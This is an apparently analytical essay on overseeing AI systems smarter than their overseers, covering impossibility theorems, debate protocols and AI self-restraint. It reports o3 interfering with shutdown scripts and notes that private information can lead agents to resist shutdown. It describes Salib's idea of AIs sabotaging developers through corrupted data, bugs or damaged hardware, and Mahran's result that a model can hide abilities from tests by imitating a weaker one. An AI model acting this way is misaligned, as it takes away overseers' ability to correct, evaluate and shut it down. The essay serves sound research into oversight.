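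In their first experiment, an agent learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava on it. The simulated overseer was much worse at the task than the agent. It could reliably recognise lava but did not know where the agent was going, so it could correct the agent only by choosing a safe move at random. After 2,500 rounds of training, the agent no longer entered the lava, and it asked for help on about 28 per cent of its steps.

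The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant might, for example, give the wrong guest access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. A second language model played the human overseer, and the researchers had already labelled the risks and set penalties for them. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to consult each other if someone already knows which steps are dangerous. An agent that knows more than its overseer may have a good reason not to ask. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off.

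### Would an AI want a smarter successor?

Salib argues that a capable AI might restrain its own growth without being designed to. People worry that a more intelligent machine will have different goals and pursue them at human expense. An AI considering building a better version of itself has the same reason to worry, because the better version might not share its goals.

An AI may find it hard to copy its goal into its successor, because training can produce a system that values something slightly different from what its developers rewarded. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected them all before opening the last chest. Similarly,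 an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting was faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard the result as a failure.

An AI would avoid this mistake only if it recognised the danger in time. Salib asks which ability AI will gain first: recognising the danger, improving itself, or aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that can already align its successor has no reason to delay improving itself. But Salib expects recognising the danger to come first because it is easiest. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that if alignment turned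 out to be the easiest of the three, people would probably solve it soon themselves.

One objection is that an AI can grow without changing its goals, for example by running a million exact copies of itself. Salib answers that if the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy is a competitor, and that large groups often act against their members' wishes anyway. The AI could also run on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this is relatively safe for the AI but thinks it might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice. That seems too optimistic, since the AI might instead rent more computers or make its software more efficient.

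The AI might also improve itself in small steps and stop if its goals began to change. Salib replies that the changed version would want to keep its new goals. So the original would have to predict the change, which might require understanding its own internal workings much better than anyone now understands those of a neural network.

A more serious objection is that building a successor may be worth the risk. Suppose an AI can achieve one unit of its goal as it is, while a successor that shared the goal could achieve a hundred. Even if any other successor would achieve nothing, building one achieves more on average when the chance that it shares the goal is above 1 per cent. An AI that could safely wait might do better to solve alignment first. But Salib himself expects developers to stop running obsolete models, so an AI that waits may no longer be running when alignment is solved. The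 Forethought discussion suggests designing AIs to be risk-averse, so that each further gain matters less to them than the last. Such an AI might decline to build a successor, but developers would first have to succeed in making it risk-averse.

Developers may also tell an AI to build its successor even if doing so conflicts with the AI's goals. Salib suggests that AIs could resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. Such sabotage might slow the growth of AI, but it would mean that developers had failed to control their systems.

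### The trouble with proving a successor safe

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a stricter, mathematical version of this problem. In this version, an agent acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The action in question is building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot work out everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs a general principle that whatever the axioms prove safe really is safe.

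The agent seems to rely on this principle whenever it acts on a proof. But it can't prove the principle, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. An agent that could prove the general principle could prove it for the statement "blowing up the factory is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that blowing up the factory is safe. The same would be true of every other action, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

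The agent can prove such a principle for a successor with weaker axioms. That successor can in turn trust only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss partial solutions in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) and treat the general problem as open.

The obstacle should not be expected to stop real systems from growing, because it applies to agents that insist on proof. A language model acts without proving anything, and its developers release it based on tests. An agent that accepted a 99.9 per cent chance that its successor was safe could go ahead and build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were trying to overcome the obstacle, because they wanted an agent that could improve itself without losing its original goals. Their result mainly shows that even a very careful agent cannot get complete assurance about an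 equally powerful successor through this kind of proof.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of current systems have mostly relied on written instructions and training. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to seek power in unauthorised ways, escape monitoring or influence their own training without permission. A 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from adopting goals beyond those their instructions imply, and specifically from evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves.

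Neither document calls for a model to remain at its present level of ability. A developer may still train it further or have it help build a better system. Both documents also allow a model to acquire what its task requires, so somebody has to judge how much that is. If a model rents forty servers to speed up a shop's website, an engineer can look at the traffic and decide whether four would have been enough, but if it requests ten thousand processors to search for a drug, the engineer may have to rely on the model's own estimate.

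There is some evidence on the related question of whether models let people switch them off. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned that the computer might shut down before it finished. The model interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The instruction made a large difference, but someone who needs to switch off a machine would want a lower failure rate. Whether a model allows shutdown is also easier to test than whether it restrains its own growth, because anyone can tell whether the computer shut down.

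## Theorems on what a weaker overseer cannot know

An overseer would like to know whether a system has shut down, what it will do next, whether it is safe to run and which abilities it has. Several researchers have tried to prove limits on how much of this anyone can know, and most disagreement about their theorems concerns the assumptions.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

When the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The proof uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.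 If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make the same moves and play as well as it did. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict its moves, at least without a computer's help.

You can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but you would still bet on it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how both can be true by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that you missed a reason for it, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it drew a bad one. The difference is that you know Deep Blue chooses its moves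 to win, and your probabilities don't capture that.

The principle assumes a domain too complicated for perfect play. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Predicting the result also requires knowing the goal. We know Deep Blue's goal because the rules of chess define it. If we don't know a system's goal, we can predict only that the system will probably achieve it. We may still recognise its methods. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables transport electricity without knowing what the electricity is for. An overseer might similarly notice that a system is acquiring computers without knowing why.

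A weaker overseer also has a hard time telling how far ahead a system is. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. He can tell who is better only from the result, which an overseer may not have.

An overseer therefore has to approve a more intelligent system without knowing exactly what it will do, relying instead on more abstract knowledge of how it chooses. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent tries to turn that kind of knowledge about its successor into a proof.

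### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An overseer who knows what is happening may still have too few ways to respond. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this mathematically as the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

Suppose that one of eight equally likely disturbances hits a factory each day. The manager can see which one it is, but has only two possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The manager has to assign each of the eight disturbances to one of the two responses, so at least one response must deal with four or more of them. Those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes. However clever the manager is, at least four outcomes remain possible. In terms of information, the disturbances have three bits of variety and the responses can remove only one:

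$$\log_2 8-\log_2 2 = 2 \text{ bits, or four outcomes.}$$

If a more intelligent system can present its overseer with a million different situations and the overseer has a thousand responses, by the same argument at least a thousand outcomes remain possible.

But an overseer may not need to control the outcome that closely. The manager might care only about preventing fires. If each disturbance leads to a fire under at most one of the two responses, the manager can always choose the other and prevent every fire, though at least four outcomes will still be possible. The overseer of an AI system may likewise need only to block a coarse class of outcomes, such as those in which the system copies itself to another company's computers, and can let everything else vary.

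The condition about different outcomes also fails for switching a machine off, the response that overseers care about most. Switching it off leads to much the same result whatever the machine was about to do, so one switch can deal with any number of disturbances. But the overseer still has to know when to use it. Ashby assumes that the manager can see every disturbance as it arrives, which is optimistic when the disturbance is a plan by something more intelligent than the manager.

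### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure lets an overseer correctly determine, for every program, whether it would harm humans before running it. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve this problem.

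Suppose a harm checker could always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether a program will cause harm. For any program, you could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful only after the first finishes. The second program causes harm if and only if the first one stops, so you could use the checker to find out whether any program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist.

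To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program, that it may receive any program as input from the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it. The Max Planck Society, where some of them worked, made a much broader claim when it announced the result as *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

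*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers only need to check the program they are about to run, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved much more useful software correct, including an operating system.

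Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that proof techniques work only for very restricted programs and that a machine so restricted could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that developers could build even a superhuman AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can also carry out any program, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER seems right about what the theorem proves, though it also admits that a system could be predictable in principle and still be far too complicated to predict in practice.

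Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Their theorem also leaves room for a more cautious checker, which would run only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never run a harmful one if its proofs were sound and its definition of harm were right. Overseers would then have to decide how much usefulness to give up, as they do with boxes.

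The theorem does not depend on an intelligence gap either. The overseer could be a superintelligence and the program under inspection could be short and unintelligent, but there would still be no general procedure. So the theorem gives no reason to think containment becomes harder as the gap widens.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, which are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best five-state machine known when they wrote stops after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could be sure it was the best, because about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved whether they did. Volunteers settled the question in 2024 with a proof that they checked using a proof assistant, software that verifies every step. Enough work can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. But the best six-state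 machine that Alfonseca and colleagues mention runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, and an AI system is considerably more complicated than a six-state machine.

### Legg's theorem about predictors

Theorems about prediction can also compare the predictor with what it predicts. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asks how complex a program must be to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. He measures the complexity of an endless sequence of zeros and ones by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

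Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. The proof uses a program that runs a given predictor at each step and outputs the opposite digit, so the predictor gets every digit of the sequence wrong. This program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits must fail on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits must therefore be at least about 1,950 bits long.

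The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than *n* that can learn everything up to *n*. But he proves that no one can identify such predictors by mathematics alone beyond a certain *n*, which he estimates at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. If a proof existed that some predictor could learn everything up to a very large *n*, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. That program would be a shorter description of the predictor than the bound allows. An overseer might therefore have an extremely powerful predictor without being able to prove how powerful it is.

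Legg's theorem requires an overseer to be as complex as the system it oversees only if the overseer must predict every system up to that level of complexity. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence has a million random digits followed only by zeros, a program that always guesses zero will be right about every digit after the first million. An overseer who needs to predict only one system, particularly one designed to be predictable, may be much simpler than that system.

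Complexity in Legg's sense is also a poor measure of intelligence. A telephone directory takes more bits to describe than a good chess algorithm. Besides, the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to generate. Legg shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, which probably includes anything a real machine would output at length. But this predictor tries every possible program up to a certain length, and would need more than 10^60 steps to make a prediction after seeing 100 digits.

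A real overseer is more likely to lack computing time than complexity. Legg points out that his argument still works if we measure complexity by computing time, since reversing a predicted digit takes almost no time. A system with slightly more computing time than its overseer could run the overseer's prediction method and then do the opposite of what it predicts. This version of the argument is the most relevant to the intelligence gap, and it suggests that overseers should not let a system have a copy of the method they use to predict it.

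### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". A trusted system is one that some group of people assume to be accurate. A human-level system has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

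Suppose the system's job is to decide whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that asks the system whether this program will stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system cannot answer yes, because its answer would then be false, so the program will stop. People who trust the system can conclude this from the argument, but the system can never give that answer. It therefore fails to solve a problem that people can solve, and is not human-level. Retraining it to recognise the program won't help, because someone can write the same kind of program about the retrained system.

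Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to a program that does something harmful if the system certifies it as harmless. An accurate system will never certify it, so the program is harmless, and people who trust the system know this. The consequence for an AI guardrail would be fairly mild, since it would just block a harmless program.

Much of the result comes from the definition of "human-level". A system that solved every open problem in mathematics would fall short of it by failing at this one puzzle, and so would any reliable person. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim, and Bob trusts her. Consider the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence." If she asserted it, it would be false, so she never will, which makes it true. Bob can say so but Alice can't, so by the same standard she is not human-level. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made this sort of objection in 1962 to J. R. Lucas,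 who had argued from Gödel's theorems that minds are superior to machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that humans are superior in general.

The definition of trust also gives people an advantage, because it lets them assume that the system is accurate even if they have not proved it. They need this assumption to prove that the program stops. Without it, they can prove only that the program stops if the system is accurate, which the system could also prove. If the assumption is wrong, their conclusion about the program may be wrong too.

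The definition of accuracy allows no errors. Panigrahy and Sharan relax this by letting the system answer with probabilities, and show that there will still be a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent but on which the system must give no answer. Their version of calibration is unusually demanding. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance, but Panigrahy and Sharan require the system's probability to be within 25 percentage points of the true one for every program it answers about. Most people would be happy with a system that was right about almost everything and occasionally wrong, and neither version of the theorem applies to such a system.

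In this theorem, people know something that the machine cannot output. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can expect from a trusted AI checker, but it doesn't show that people cannot judge a system more intelligent than themselves.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a theory that addresses that question more directly. It describes an evaluator by which inputs it can tell apart. If two inputs look the same to the evaluator, it must give both the same verdict. Mahran calls the resulting grouping of inputs a partition, and examines what an evaluator can learn from testing a system that makes finer or coarser distinctions than the evaluator does.

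In his example, a marker reads worked solutions to a maths problem. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, so there are twenty possible solutions. The marker looks only at the final answer, so she can distinguish only ten groups of two. She tests examinees by showing them a solution and asking for one that looks the same to her. An examinee can pass every time by matching the final answer, whether or not they also read the reasoning, so the marker cannot tell from the replies which kind of examinee she is testing. But an examinee who misreads 8 as 3 has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3, and will get one of them wrong.

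An evaluator can therefore learn from a failure that the examinee misses a distinction, but can never learn from a pass that the examinee makes no finer distinctions than the evaluator does. A marker who suspected everyone who failed of hiding an ability would accuse the honest examinee who misreads 8 and never the one who was secretly reading the reasoning. Mahran concludes that a developer cannot show from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability without assuming that the model is cooperating. This is a problem for ability tripwires, which shut a system down when tests find a new skill.

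Combining evaluators helps only if they notice different things. A second marker who checks only whether the reasoning is valid can sort the solutions into just two groups, so by most standards he is a worse judge than the first. Yet together the two markers can tell all twenty solutions apart. Adding any number of markers who look only at final answers would not help further. Several oracles trained on the same text may be similarly redundant. Even together, the two markers cannot tell whether an examinee who ignores the reasoning is unable to read it or is pretending, because an exact imitation of a weaker examinee behaves the same way as a real one.

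It also matters whether the system controls what the overseer sees. Suppose an AI agent writes a report on which files it changed and why, and a log that it cannot alter records which files it changed. If the overseer compares the two, the agent can lie about its reasons without being caught, but not about the files. In general, it can hide only what every channel outside its control fails to record. Mahran therefore recommends adding a channel that the system cannot influence instead of studying the system's own account more closely. His proof requires that the overseer check the channels for consistency and that the agent's deception not disturb the other channels.

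The basic theorem, that an evaluator cannot distinguish what it cannot distinguish, is close to a tautology. Its value is in working out the consequences. The theory also counts any system that can copy its input as having perfect discrimination, so a photocopier would pass the marker's test. Mahran therefore treats discrimination as necessary for competence but not sufficient. He proves that a sharper system could imitate a weaker one, but not that it could work out how. It would need to know what the evaluator notices, and real systems may get this wrong. The theory also doesn't cover tests that alter the model, such as by retraining it, or debates in which a second system points out a difference the judge missed.

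### Yampolskiy's wider claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has drawn much broader conclusions from limits like these. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box, "regardless of circumstances". He later argued that advanced AI will be unpredictable and incomprehensible, and his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that people cannot fully control it.

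Vinge's Principle supports his claim about unpredictability for exact actions but not for results, which people can sometimes predict with great confidence.

Yampolskiy uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that, for some of a system's decisions, no human could completely understand a perfectly accurate explanation. This is probably true, partly for a reason that also underlies Legg's theorem: some objects have no description much shorter than themselves, and a person can hold only so much in mind. But people use and repair modern operating systems even though nobody completely understands every line. An overseer needs to know whether a decision is acceptable, which may take much less than a complete explanation. In an interactive proof, a weak checker can question a stronger machine to verify some answers that the checker could never have worked out itself.

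The containment theorem supports the claim that no test can correctly classify every AI as safe or unsafe. Developers may still be able to prove what they need to know about a particular system, or accept a small risk of being wrong, so the theorem doesn't imply that nobody should release an AI.

Yampolskiy's claim about uncontrollability depends heavily on the word "fully". One of his arguments is that no system can obey every possible order, because it could neither obey nor disobey the order "Disobey!". This argument has the same self-referential form as Panigrahy and Sharan's puzzle, and about as little practical importance, because an overseer can avoid giving that order. None of these theorems settles whether people can keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves, but Mahran's result in particular gives overseers a good reason to distrust a reassuring test.

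## Theorems on what a weaker overseer can check

An overseer who cannot predict a system may still be able to check its answers. A Sudoku puzzle might take you an hour to solve, but you can check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and repeats no digit in any row, column or box. You don't need to know how the solver found the answer, or whether the solver is more intelligent than you. Most theorems about scalable oversight are attempts to extend this advantage to answers that are much harder to check than a Sudoku grid.

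### Is checking easier than finding?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including alignment research. If so, AI systems could do much of that research while people judged the results. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he discussed some counterexamples, such as writing your own signature, which is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He replied that the claim only has to hold for the tasks people care about, and that it holds for academic research.

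Paul Christiano defends the premise with everyday examples. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such examples are a biased sample, because people choose puzzles whose answers they can check and prefer to pay for work they can check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that stops, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop. Christiano answered that a customer who receives an incomprehensible program can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This is reasonable when the programmer is honest, but a dishonest programmer would look for a program that only seems simple.

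Suppose a contractor delivers 100,000 lines of code for controlling a dam and has hidden one dangerous line among them. A reviewer who has time to read 1,000 lines at random has a 1 per cent chance of reading the dangerous one, and would have to read every line to be sure of finding it. But if a second programmer tells the reviewer that line 61,204 opens the gates every 29 February, the reviewer can confirm this in minutes.

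Christiano thinks the important question is whether reviewers can recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out, because overseers can use AI systems to look for flaws. He examined some entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth was not reassured, and argued that if some flaws are too subtle for people to recognise even with help, they will mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known examples proves little. He also pointed out that juries are unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to attack the other's case.

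Christiano seems right about flaws that a critic can demonstrate. If the reviewer cannot follow the second programmer's explanation, the programmer can demonstrate the flaw by opening the gates on a test system. But confirming some flaws does not prove that no others remain, so the reviewer still has to trust the critic to have found and reported them all. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) claims that for AI systems that write software, checking the work has already become harder than generating it.

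### What debate adds to a proof

Complexity theory makes the dispute more precise by sorting problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that someone can check in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the question of whether a very large Sudoku has a solution, since the finished grid is the proof. It usually also includes the question of whether a program ever fails on an input of a given size, because one failing input proves that it does. There may be no short proof that the program never fails.

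PSPACE is the larger class of questions that a computer can answer with limited memory but unlimited time. Limited memory still allows very long computations, since a counter with only 100 binary digits can pass through about 10^30 values. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. A computer can answer it by trying every line of play, one at a time, and reusing the same memory. A written proof that the first player can win might have to cover every reply the opponent could make.

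In an interactive proof, the checker can ask questions that the other side cannot anticipate. For example, a friend tells a colour-blind man that two balls, which look identical to him, are red and green. The man puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't at random, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. A friend who was bluffing would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. So 20 correct answers give the man strong evidence that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

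A famous theorem extends this method to the whole of PSPACE, so a single powerful system could convince a polynomial-time checker of any correct answer in that class. But the theorem applies only when the checker can see inside the whole computation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight of AI often has to treat part of the computation as a black box. For example, people can judge what is acceptable but cannot write down the formula they use. Theorems about debate still hold with such a black box.

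*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, if one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday, the other, Bob, can recommend Bali. Alice may object that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may reply that an express service takes two weeks. You don't have to hear everything about either place, because each side picks the point it thinks will decide the matter.

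Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. With no debaters, the judge can answer only what it can compute itself. With one debater, it can check a proposed proof, as in NP. Each further turn lets one debater answer the other's last objection, and a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question is enough for PSPACE. Similarly, a novice who could not evaluate a single move in a professional game of Go can count the score at the end.

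Suppose Alice and Bob dispute the sum of 1,024 numbers. The true sum is 50,000, but Alice says it is 50,100. The judge asks her for the sums of the first and second halves, and she says 24,000 and 26,100. The judge checks that these add up to her total. Bob knows that the second half adds up to 26,000, so he disputes that half, and Alice has to divide it again. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds they are arguing about one number. Alice says it is 147. The judge looks at the number, sees that it is 47, and declares Bob the winner.

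Alice could not have avoided being caught by splitting her false total differently, because if both halves were right, the total would be too. If she had told the truth, Bob could only have led the judge to a number she had stated correctly. The judge does ten additions and looks at one number instead of adding up all 1,024. A list of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's share of the work can remain tiny in general. If a circuit with a million logical components can compute the answer, a judge can decide a suitable debate about it by reading at most about 23 bits of what the debaters wrote. But this figure covers only the judge's reading. A debater still has to know which half of the list contains the error, and the original theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power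 to find out.

### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes the main theoretical difficulty with debate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played the debaters and judges, often on physics questions. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose the more convenient meaning. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the claim and let the opponent question the copy, which does not know how the debate continued. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

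Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can say that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range this way. If the argument ends up with 1,024 parts and only one is false, an honest debater who chooses halves at random will reach the false one about once in 1,024 debates.

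The judge cannot simply believe a debater who says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Whether the claim is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, a critic who cannot name a faulty step, and steps that look fine whenever anyone checks them.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably tell the two sides apart in the RSA-2048 case, because the test is so much easier than factoring. They saw no such difference in the physics questions they studied. A dishonest debater there could keep adding relevant claims that each had about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer was wrong. With enough of these claims, the debater would probably have plenty of false premises to support a false answer, without knowing which premises were false.

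A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more conclusions than they could prove to a layperson step by step. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and without them the argument may be too long for the expert to spot a mistake. If the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, the conclusions a judge can trust shrink from PSPACE to the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few errors.

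### Protecting the honest side

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In the simplest version, Alice presents a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob works through them and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can always find the error because he never has to search for anything Alice left out.

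The protocols also cover systems that involve chance, which the original proposal did not handle well. If Alice could choose the random events in a simulated epidemic, she could reach an absurd death toll through infections that are each plausible, and Bob would have no single step to dispute.

This approach requires a complete argument that is short enough to write. For a large change to a computer program, the argument would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. For example, if the human version's length were the cube of the AI's, a 10,000-step argument would become a trillion steps long. Producing it would be infeasible for the honest side, even though the work would still be polynomial.

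Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by no longer requiring the honest critic to find the error. In their protocol:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.
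4. In the last round, human judgement settles a claim that is simple enough to judge directly.

In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The protocol compares each estimate with the value implied by his estimates one level down, and compares the last estimate with the human verdict.

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. Bob assigns each a 1 per cent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point, and she gains almost nothing. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error will be even smaller. In the earlier form of debate, Bob had to pick the false subclaim himself.

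Bob could also be the dishonest one, and try to defeat a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. An honest Alice can beat him under two conditions. She must know the right answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true value,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

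For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of the 40 would leave a tie, so a sceptic has to give each favourable study a one-in-four chance of being wrong to be sure of removing the majority. This corresponds to a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, with a ρ of 100. One wrong step invalidates it, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail.

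An honest debater who knows only unstable arguments may therefore lose even when both sides know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and they prefer it to reject both. An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. This would not help with unstable arguments that nobody can formalise, such as a criminal case that depends on every link in a chain of testimony.

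The theorem's "comparable effort" is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on how much more includes a factor of eight for every subclaim into which Alice divides a claim, so with ten subclaims that factor alone is about a billion. Training can also require many debates. With five levels and a ρ of 4, developers might have to run about a thousand debates to get a useful signal, compared with about 100,000 if Bob had to pick one of ten subclaims at random at each level.

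The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to build him. It constructs his estimates by repeatedly comparing them with the truth, which would take too much computation to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also contained an error, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it.

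### Rewinding a single system

All these versions of debate need one debater to play honestly, which an overseer who distrusts every available AI system may not want to assume. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that, in theory, a proof by a single system can offer the same guarantees as a debate if the honest opponent in that debate needs only modest computing power.

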